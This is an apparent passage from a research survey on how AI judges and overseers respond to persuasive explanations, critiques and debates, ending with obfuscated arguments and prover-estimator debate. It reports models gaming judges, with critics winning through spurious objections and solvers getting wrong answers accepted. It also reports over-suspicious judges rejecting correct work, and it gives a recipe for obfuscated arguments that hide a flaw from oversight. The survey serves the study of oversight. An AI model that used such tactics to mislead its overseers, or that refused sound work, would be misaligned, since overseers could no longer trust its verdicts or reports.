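| Persuasive wording, judge more suspicious | 92% | 40% | 1.66 | +0.58 |

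The lenient judge and the less discriminating one both reject 60% of the flawed arguments, so a test has to include sound arguments to distinguish them. The distinction matters because a supervisor could correct for leniency by requiring more confidence before accepting an argument, but a stricter threshold can't restore a judge's lost ability to tell sound arguments from flawed ones.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) used these measures in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They had 14 models judge 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. The models saw each answer either alone or with an explanation supporting it. The explanations included ordinary justifications, step-by-step reasoning, and arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques.

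| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. On average, the criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the explanation, while d′ showed no clear change. Most of this effect would be missed by looking only at overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because accepting more correct answers largely made up for accepting more wrong ones.

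Persuasive arguments had no more effect than ordinary justifications, and the techniques that raters found most rhetorical didn't work better than the rest. Generic explanations that didn't address the answer made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from another question made them much stricter. The judges seem to have been swayed by a specific, coherent reason for the answer. The supporter of the minibuses might therefore gain more from a plausible explanation of why the minibuses save money than from words like "unquestionably". That explanation would be new content, so it belongs in a separate version of the argument.

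Some results differed from the averages. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw explanations, it rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so it got better at telling them apart, but it became more lenient on a second set of questions. Even on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive arguments reduced their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

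*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that, on factual and mathematical questions, weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked good misled them too.

### Who presents the argument

The same argument can persuade a model more often when it comes from the user. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with another model's reasoning for a different answer. When the challenge came as a reply from the user, the models switched to the new answer 56% of the time on average. When they saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one, they picked the new answer 44% of the time. Only GPT-4o mini picked the new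 answer more often in the side-by-side comparison.

The most effective challenge gave no reasons. When the user wrote only that "the answer should be" a certain option, the models switched answers 84.5% of the time and gave up 76% of their correct answers. They switched 49% of the time when the user pointed to the first place where the two lines of reasoning diverged. Casual tone may not fully explain the difference, because the formal challenges also included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis. A model could also interpret "the answer should be C" as an instruction.

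Side-by-side comparison was also the best way to correct mistakes. The models changed wrong answers more often than correct ones in every format, but the gap was largest with side-by-side comparison, at about 25 percentage points versus 17 for the bare assertion. Designers should therefore present the bus argument as a letter from a third party. They could add a condition in which the user argues for the minibuses, since people often ask models about their own views.

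Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models write arguments for each side of 15 court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Models in 20 set-ups then decided which party should win. The stronger advocates won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and between 63% and 91% in the most uneven pairings. If the quality of the advocates made no difference, each would win about half the time.

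This is not necessarily a fault, because a good judge should respond to better arguments. To test whether content or style was responsible, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. In all eight comparisons, an advocate with the summary won more often than the same model without it, although only one of the differences was significant on its own. Content therefore seems to matter, but the test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from style. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human ratings could not settle the question either.

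A model may be hard to persuade because it can't follow the arguments. GPT-5-nano, at its minimal reasoning setting, was the judge least affected by the quality of the advocates. But in a further test with the strongest and weakest advocates, it changed its decision 58% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. When it was given an argument only for the side it had decided against, it changed its decision in 82% of cases. A model that gave the same answers to the plain and persuasive bus arguments could likewise be ignoring the premises in both.

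Even plain arguments can change a model's answer. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models simple one-sentence arguments for one side of 30 disputed questions in history, politics and religion. When asked directly for a yes or no, Llama 3.3 70B supported that side on 10% of the questions without the arguments and on 43% with them. The effect was smaller when the arguments came from a different question, so their content was at least partly responsible. Comparing a persuasively worded argument with no argument would therefore exaggerate the effect of the wording.

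### How people respond to manipulation

People are open to this kind of influence too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 participants to read a debate between two models about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, which was either using an early piece of information to influence how participants read the rest, using fallacies, adding jargon, or making its case longer. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

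Manipulation moved choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore can't show which technique works best, or that any particular one works.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation. The debates also came from only four stories.

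Liu and colleagues tried to separate content from style by using one plan for each side's arguments and evidence and another for the style. But the longer speeches needed an extra supporting reason, and the technique that relied on early information changed where that information appeared. Only the jargon and fallacy versions kept the original content plan, and a fallacy arguably changes the reasoning as well as the wording.

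The order of the speakers mattered more than the manipulation did. Participants chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that suspect spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Designers should therefore keep the premises in the same order in the plain and persuasive versions of an argument.

None of these studies measured location, as the table shows.

| Study | Answer recorded | Good and bad cases compared? |
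|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Score from 0 to 5 | No, wrong solutions only |
| Cai and colleagues | Verdict on a four-point scale | Yes |
| Kim and Khashabi | Final choice of answer | Yes |
| Suttle and Lillis | Winning party | No agreed right answers |
| Cisneros-Velarde | Position on a disputed question | No agreed right answers |
| Jhang | Change in a probability | Only the right direction was known |
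| Liu and colleagues | Suspect chosen | Yes |

Some participants in the detective study explained their choices, which is the closest any of this work comes to showing whether people can find an argument's weakest premise. Those who focused on physical evidence chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But the researchers had no labels for the weakest step in each side's case, so they could not check whether anyone had found it.

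### Distrusting an argument because it is well written

A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound argument because it seems too polished. Such a model looks hard to fool if it is tested only on flawed arguments. When Hwang and colleagues added a claim that most people agreed with the answer to wrong solutions, GPT-4o gave those solutions lower scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. It may have checked the mathematics more carefully, or it may have marked the solutions down for an irrelevant sentence. The study included no correct solutions, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

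People may react similarly. Of the 88 participants in the detective study who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48% chose it, compared with 63% of the others. Since that side was right in half of the manipulated debates, automatically distrusting it would be no better than guessing. But participants answered the question about bias after making their choice, so some may have been quicker to see bias in the side they had already rejected.

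Models do reject good work for bad reasons even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 934 cases in which model overseers had rejected correct work. Many of these rejections happened because the overseer couldn't tell which option a piece of evidence was about. Once the researchers labelled the evidence clearly, about half of the remaining false rejections came from treating "not proven" as "wrong". *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct programs for being inefficient when nobody had asked for efficiency, or for mistakes that weren't there.

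Some judges err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, this accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors made by the best three. A warning against persuasive language might help judges like these but make suspicious ones worse. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to decide conservatively raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0 point. Designers should also test any such warning on sound arguments before relying on it.

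Some researchers train and test models on both resisting misleading persuasion and accepting good persuasion. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compares models trained to do both with models trained only to resist or only to accept. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures how often misleading persuasion makes a model abandon a correct answer, and how often good persuasion makes it correct a wrong one. A model that never changed its answer would do perfectly on the first measure and fail completely on the second.

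For the bus argument, the persuasive but sound version tests whether a model is too suspicious. The supporter still uses jargon and says "unquestionably", but now has a year of results to back up P3. A model that rejects this version but accepts the plain one is reacting to the style. If it accepts both but names P3 as the weakest premise in the persuasive version and P2 in the plain one, its verdict is right, but the style has still misled it about which premise is weakest.

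## Giving the judge a critic or two opposing debaters

A judge who cannot find the weakest premise alone may still recognise it when someone points it out. A councillor who knows little about transport might accept P3 at first, then read the objection about drivers' hours and see why it matters. Researchers have used this idea in two set-ups. In *critique*, a model writes objections to an argument or answer, and the judge reads them before deciding. In *debate*, two models defend opposite answers, and each gains by exposing the weakest point in the other's case.

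Both set-ups assume that a flaw is easier to recognise than to find. This is plausible for the bus argument, because anyone can divide an hourly cost by a number of passengers. But the judge also has to recognise bad objections, and some arguments are so long and tangled that no critic can say which step fails. Most experiments measure only whether the judge's verdict improves, which can happen even if nobody names the real flaw.

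### Early work on debate and critique

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

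One of their examples shows how a debate could locate a false step. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million and must also say how many are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too, and Bob says which half. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

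Everyday arguments don't divide so neatly, but a similar rule could apply. Irving and colleagues expect a good debater to pursue one line of argument, and a debater who switches loses. The premise a debater attacks can therefore be treated as its answer to which premise is weakest. If Bob opposes the minibuses and spends all his turns on P1, he has chosen badly, even if the judge agrees with him. Irving and colleagues' only experiment could not test this, because the debaters revealed pixels of handwritten digits to an image classifier instead of arguing in words.

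The evidence for critique is more direct. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they could see eight model-written critiques. To check whether people were just accepting bad critiques, the researchers also asked some writers to produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the readers' objections valid with the critiques and 73% without, so the critiques did not noticeably increase the share of bad objections.

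That result does show that critiques helped people name a known flaw. The same study suggests that a model can detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. The researchers compared two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, the choice depended on how serious people found the flaws described in the model's critiques. The model's estimates led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. On addition problems, however, the critiques worked better.

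In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to code at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. Raters then gave other critiques credit for including that bug. The model critics caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Raters also agreed with each other more when they had the description of the bug.

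The critics sometimes invented bugs, and those that made more claims caught more real bugs but also raised more false or trivial ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

score = r + λh

where r is a trained model's rating of the critique, h is the number of passages it objects to, and λ sets how strongly to favour longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best for training. People who edited the critic's output wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than the critic did.

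A high λ favours critics that object to every premise. This is another reason why a test of whether critics can locate the weakest premise should allow only one objection, or ask critics to rank their objections and score only the top one.

### Stronger critics and weaker judges

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weak model judge a stronger one. The stronger model, called the proposer, answered a question, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw one of four things:

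- *Answer only:* the proposer's answer.
- *Consultancy:* the answer and the proposer's defence of it.
- *Opening-only debate:* the answer and an opening statement from a critic, which could agree or disagree with it.
- *Full debate:* the answer and two rounds of speeches from the proposer and the critic.

The proposer and critic were the same model with different instructions. The critic could agree with the answer, so the setup was closer to critique than to a debate between two fixed sides. The judge's score was the average of its F1 for correct answers and its F1 for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns of the table show wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a percentage of all answers.

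| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from full debate over consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
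| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. Rebuttals added almost nothing, so a single opening critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate. On the code problems, a second consultant did not have the same effect as a critic.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it checked less with a critic than without one. Among its correct verdicts, it had done its own verification in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on just five pairs of models.

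The gain also depended on how well the judge did alone. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original prompt and a judge as large as the critic, it fell to 3.3. In both cases the judge's score with debate barely changed, while its score with consultancy rose.

None of these scores measures whether anyone named the real flaw, but the transcripts contain some clear successes. In one programming problem, the critic pointed out that the code used the wrong minimum for a certain total and so accepted impossible inputs. For a tree with three nodes, the minimum is 5, but the code accepted 3. The judge worked through a new test case, confirmed the error and rejected the code, which it had accepted without the critic.

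In another problem, the critic correctly warned that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the code handled zero as a special case, and accepted the code with 99% confidence.

Conversely, a model that reviewed the transcripts classed 30% to 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because the judge had not justified them. These percentages are rough, since nobody has checked the reviewing model's classifications against human ones. In a pilot with mathematics problems, a proposer reached the right number using a key step it had not proved, and the critic accepted the step without checking it.

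The critics were unreliable. Opus 4.6 agreed with about half of the wrong puzzle answers. Qwen3.5-35B objected to about 16% of the correct programs, and other critics also invented faults in correct code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that inventing faults is easier with code than with puzzles, because a false account of what a program does can sound convincing to a judge that doesn't run it.

### People and models as judges

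Carro, Mester and colleagues used debates with two fixed sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. In consultancy, a single copy defended either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions.

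The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The table shows the percentage who chose the true statement.

| Experiment | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
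| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. Discussion after the debate made little difference, but combining people's separate votes helped. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it first appears. The debate group improved by 16 points, but it started 10 points below the consultancy group and finished only 9 points above it. With about 100 people in each experiment, a 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

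The team also ran over 40 experiments with models as judges. The next table gives the results for six of them when the researchers did not tell the model what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

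Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B are significant. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since at least one model corrected its judgements. The models also knew more of the answers at the start than people did, so they had less room to improve. Consultancy did not help Claude Sonnet 4 either, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To make the models start with mistakes, the researchers told some of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. In this condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they saw strong reasons, so some of the difference may come from how each model interpreted those instructions.

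Adding more judges did not reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions where they did not have to agree, a copy that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

The study measures only which statement the judge chose. A judge could choose the true statement about supersonic flights because its defender sounded better informed, without noticing a false claim by the other side. The researchers could use the same debates to test whether judges can find false claims, by identifying those claims in each transcript beforehand and asking judges to point to one.

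### A critic can win without finding the flaw

Another problem is that a critic trained to persuade a judge gets the same reward for a convincing false objection as for a true one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver was rewarded when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic was rewarded when the judge rejected it.

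The critic made the training more reliable. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% when it trained with the judge alone and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver increasingly learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy then fell. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it left the critic less room to explain real errors.

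The judge's task was to decide whether the final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning, so better accuracy doesn't show that the critic named the first false step. Kenton and colleagues also report that critics in a similar study by Wells and others learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Critics can win this way, just as debaters can win for the wrong side with manipulative wording, so a critic's win rate is a poor measure of its ability to find the weakest premise.

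### A test with misleading critiques

A better test would use arguments with known flaws, such as those in *FindTheFlaws*, and score the critic separately from the judge. The designers would write down each flaw in advance. The critic would read the argument and make one objection, and people who don't know which model wrote the objection would decide whether it identifies the recorded flaw. In a debate, they could check the first premise each debater attacks in the same way.

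To test the judge, the designers supply the critiques themselves and make some of them misleading. The flawed argument could be the earlier one, in which the supporter assumes that a minibus costs half as much per passenger as a bus because it costs half as much per hour, although it carries only 5 passengers an hour. In a sound version, the minibus carries 10 passengers an hour, and the supporter correctly calculates that it costs £3 per passenger, compared with £4 for a bus.

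The designers can attach the same critique to both arguments: "A minibus carries fewer passengers an hour than a bus, so each passenger must cost more." It identifies what the flawed argument leaves out, and the true cost there is £6, but it is wrong about the sound argument. Because the critique's style is the same in both cases, the judge has to do the division to tell them apart.

The test also needs to pair the flawed argument with a critique that blames a sound premise. For example, a critic might say that ridership didn't really fall and that the town just changed how it counts tickets, even though the records rule this out. The table gives invented results for two judges.

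| What the judge reads | What the designers record | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed argument, no critique | Names the real flaw | 30% | 30% |
| Flawed argument, accurate critique | Names the real flaw | 75% | 95% |
| Flawed argument, critique of a sound premise | Names the real flaw | 30% | 5% |
| Sound argument, misleading critique | Rejects the argument | 15% | 90% |

Judge B mostly repeats whatever the critic says, so it looks like the better judge if the test includes only accurate critiques. A test that recorded only verdicts would be even more misleading, because Judge B would also reject the flawed argument after reading the false objection about tickets, reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason.

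The designers should also include an empty critique, such as "this argument needs more evidence", to check whether the judge reacts to any criticism at all. Cai and colleagues used a similar control for explanations that support an answer. When judges had called an answer definitely incorrect, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after reading a plausible explanation for it, but 10% of the time after an empty one.

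For a contested argument with no definite error, the accurate critique could attack the premise that independent raters give the most weighted doubt, and the misleading one could attack a premise they consider safe. In the original bus argument, the accurate critique would be an objection to P3 about drivers' hours, and the misleading one would be an objection to P1 that the ticket records contradict. An objection to P2 would be a poor control because the raters have substantial doubts about that premise too.

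## Handling arguments whose flaw no one can find

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that is known or suspected to be wrong, but in which no one can say which step fails. A critic therefore cannot show a judge the weakest premise. A model may be right to strongly doubt the argument as a whole while doubting each particular step very little. A test has to accept this answer when it is right, but not from a model that gives it for every long argument.

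### How the problem arose in physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. To keep the questions hard for the judges, the researchers chose only judges who passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. In each round, the debaters stated claims and objected to each other's. The debate then continued on one disputed claim until the judge could decide it.

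The researchers changed the rules to stop several kinds of cheating, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later. But they found no rule that stopped a debater from building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. As far as they could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they studied, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

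Their recipe for such an argument is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, true or not.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend both of those statements in the same way, and keep going.

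An example from formal logic shows why this works. Suppose the debater wants to prove a false claim F and picks a claim A that is 50% likely to be true. The argument has two parts, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, only the first part is false, because an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If A is true, only the second part is false. So exactly one part is false, and the debater doesn't know which. Splitting both parts the same way gives four claims, again with exactly one false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being false.

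Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Both kinds can be long and have many steps where they could fail. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for comparison, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments only show that these debaters couldn't.

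### A composite number "proved" to be prime

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is composite, meaning that smaller numbers multiply to give it, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

The debater chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which side the smallest factor was on could find that factor by halving the range about 1,000 times. In the earlier example from Irving and colleagues, Bob could catch a false count of primes because he could count the primes in each half himself. Here he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

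The honest debater can cite the quick test and a proof that it works, but the dishonest debater can reply that one step of the proof must be wrong, even without knowing which step.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge. An error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike. An expert might sense that an argument was needlessly messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a judge.

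### Strong doubt about the whole, little about each step

Suppose the supporter of the minibuses backs P3 with a cost model that depends on 100 assumptions. Each is 99% likely to be right, they are independent, and the model needs all of them. The probability that they are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Yet a reviewer who picks out any one assumption as wrong has a 99% chance of being mistaken. Even with a centrality of 1, each assumption has a weighted doubt of only 0.01.

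The 63% depends on the assumptions being independent. The same doubt about each step is compatible with very different doubts about the whole:

| How the errors are related | Chance that a given step is wrong | Chance that at least one of 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All steps fail together or not at all | 1% | 1% |
| Errors are independent | 1% | 63% |
| Exactly one step is wrong | 1% | 100% |

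The logic example belongs in the last row. A test needs separate questions about the steps and about the whole argument, because the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

Designers should also ask about each step in two ways. They should use its probability given that the earlier steps are true to check the model's answer about the whole argument, and its overall probability to find the weakest step. In the version with four claims, the conditional probabilities are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. Their product is 0, which is correct because the four claims can't all be true, but the fourth claim gets a 0 only because it comes last.

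Some long arguments do have a weakest premise. If an argument rests on 100 independent assumptions, of which 99 are each 99% likely to be true and one is only 60% likely, the chance of at least one error is 78%. A good model should name the 60% assumption.

### Telling this answer from evasion

The answer form should let a model give a probability that at least one step is wrong, give a probability for each step, and reply "no step stands out". The model should also have to explain why it doubts the argument as a whole. A good reason would be the result of the quick test for the composite number or, for the cost model, perhaps a trial in which the minibuses cost more than predicted. Saying that the argument is long and makes many assumptions isn't enough, because that would apply to any long argument.

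Evaluators can catch some evasive answers by adding up the probabilities a model reports. Suppose a model assigns a 63% chance that a 100-step argument contains a flaw, but only a 0.1% chance that each step is flawed. The chance that at least one step is flawed can't exceed the sum of the step probabilities, which is 10%, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

Designers can also use numbers whose factors only they know. They divide the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 intervals, choose one interval at random, and multiply a prime from it by a larger prime. The argument then consists of 100 claims, each of which denies that there is a prime factor in one of the intervals. The designers know which claim is false, but if the number is large enough, the model can't find out. They tell the model whether the number is prime, or let it run the quick test, and include two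 kinds of control:

| Number | Chance that at least one claim is false | Correct answer about the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, easy to factor | 100% | Names the false claim |
| Composite, too large to factor | 100% | 1% chance of being false for each |
| Prime | 0% | 0% for each |

Even when the number is easy to factor, an evasive model answers that no claim stands out. A model that rates all long arguments as doubtful does the same with the claims about the prime. A model that confidently names an interval for the large composite number is almost certainly guessing.

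The designers can also check how the model responds to new information. If they tell it that the first 50 claims about the large composite number are true, its doubt about each remaining claim should rise from 1% to 2%. In the cost model, where errors are independent, confirming the first 50 assumptions should leave the doubt about each of the others at 1% and reduce the doubt about the whole from 63% to 39%.

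For arguments in ordinary prose, designers can plant flaws in similar arguments and see how many the model finds. A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, describes a similar method for debates, in which the second debater gives the first related problems with planted answers. With factoring, Bob, the second debater, could multiply two primes and challenge Alice, the first, to find them. If she can't, her failure to find a factor of the original number is very weak evidence that none exists. The post presents this as a partial solution that works for only some kinds of problem.

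When a model finds no flaw in an argument, this is stronger evidence that the argument is sound if the model finds a larger share of planted flaws. Suppose an argument has a 63% chance of containing an error, and the model finds none. If the model finds 90% of planted flaws in similar arguments, the chance of an error falls to about 15%, ignoring false alarms. If it finds only 10%, the chance is still about 61%.

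### Prover-estimator debate

Small doubts are also hard to reward. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the right probability for a claim is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time. They therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of only on who won.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a whole debate around such probabilities, so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, gives an answer and defends it. Bob, the *estimator*, gives only probabilities, starting with one for the original claim. Each round then has five steps:

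1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into parts that together settle whether it is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts.
4. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob gets the opposite.
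5. Alice chooses a part whose probability she thinks is wrong, and it becomes the next claim.

In the last round, a human's judgement of the claim replaces the implied probability. Later rounds have larger rewards, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob contradicts himself or the human contradicts him.

Suppose Bob gives P3 a probability of 0.30 and Alice says this is too low. She splits P3 into the claim that minibuses would carry the same passengers and the claim that they would do it for less money. If Bob's answers about these parts imply 0.70 for P3, Alice gains 0.40, before any weighting for the round. If she had said "too high", she would have lost 0.40.

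Suppose Alice is defending the false claim that a large composite number is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Neither side knows where the factor is, so Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If they could check it, she would gain 0.10 nine times out of ten and lose 0.90 the other time, so her average gain would be zero. Bob can therefore strongly doubt the whole argument while only slightly doubting each claim, and Alice can't profit by challenging his estimates.

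Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- *Completeness:* if Alice is honest, knows the answers to all the parts and splits her claims in a stable way, she can expect at least a certain minimum reward, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness:* for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who limits her average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 60% of the time, she gets at most about 60% of the minimum.

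Soundness holds on average over many questions, so a false answer can still win a particular debate. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method of constructing him requires the correct answers, so training would have to find him another way. Bob's work could grow more than eightfold with each extra part in a split, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time.

### What stability requires

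An argument is *stable* if small errors in the probabilities of its parts cause only small errors in the probability of the whole. More exactly, if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the whole has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity.

Suppose the supporter has three pieces of evidence for P3, and any two would be enough. Then ρ is 1.5, so a 10% doubt about each piece allows at most a 15% doubt about P3. If P3 needed all three, ρ would be 3 and the doubt about P3 could reach 30%. For the cost model with 100 assumptions, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each could add up to certainty that at least one is wrong.

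The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained an error. That version defined stability by the conditional probabilities of the parts. The July 2026 version uses their overall probabilities, which are 3/4 each for the four logic claims. The difference matters because mistakes in different parts can be linked. If exactly one of 100 parts is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each part is 99% likely to be right, but the last is certain to be wrong if all the others are right. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors starting with the new version.

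An honest Alice can lose when she can only offer an unstable argument, even if every step in it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. In their terms, stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

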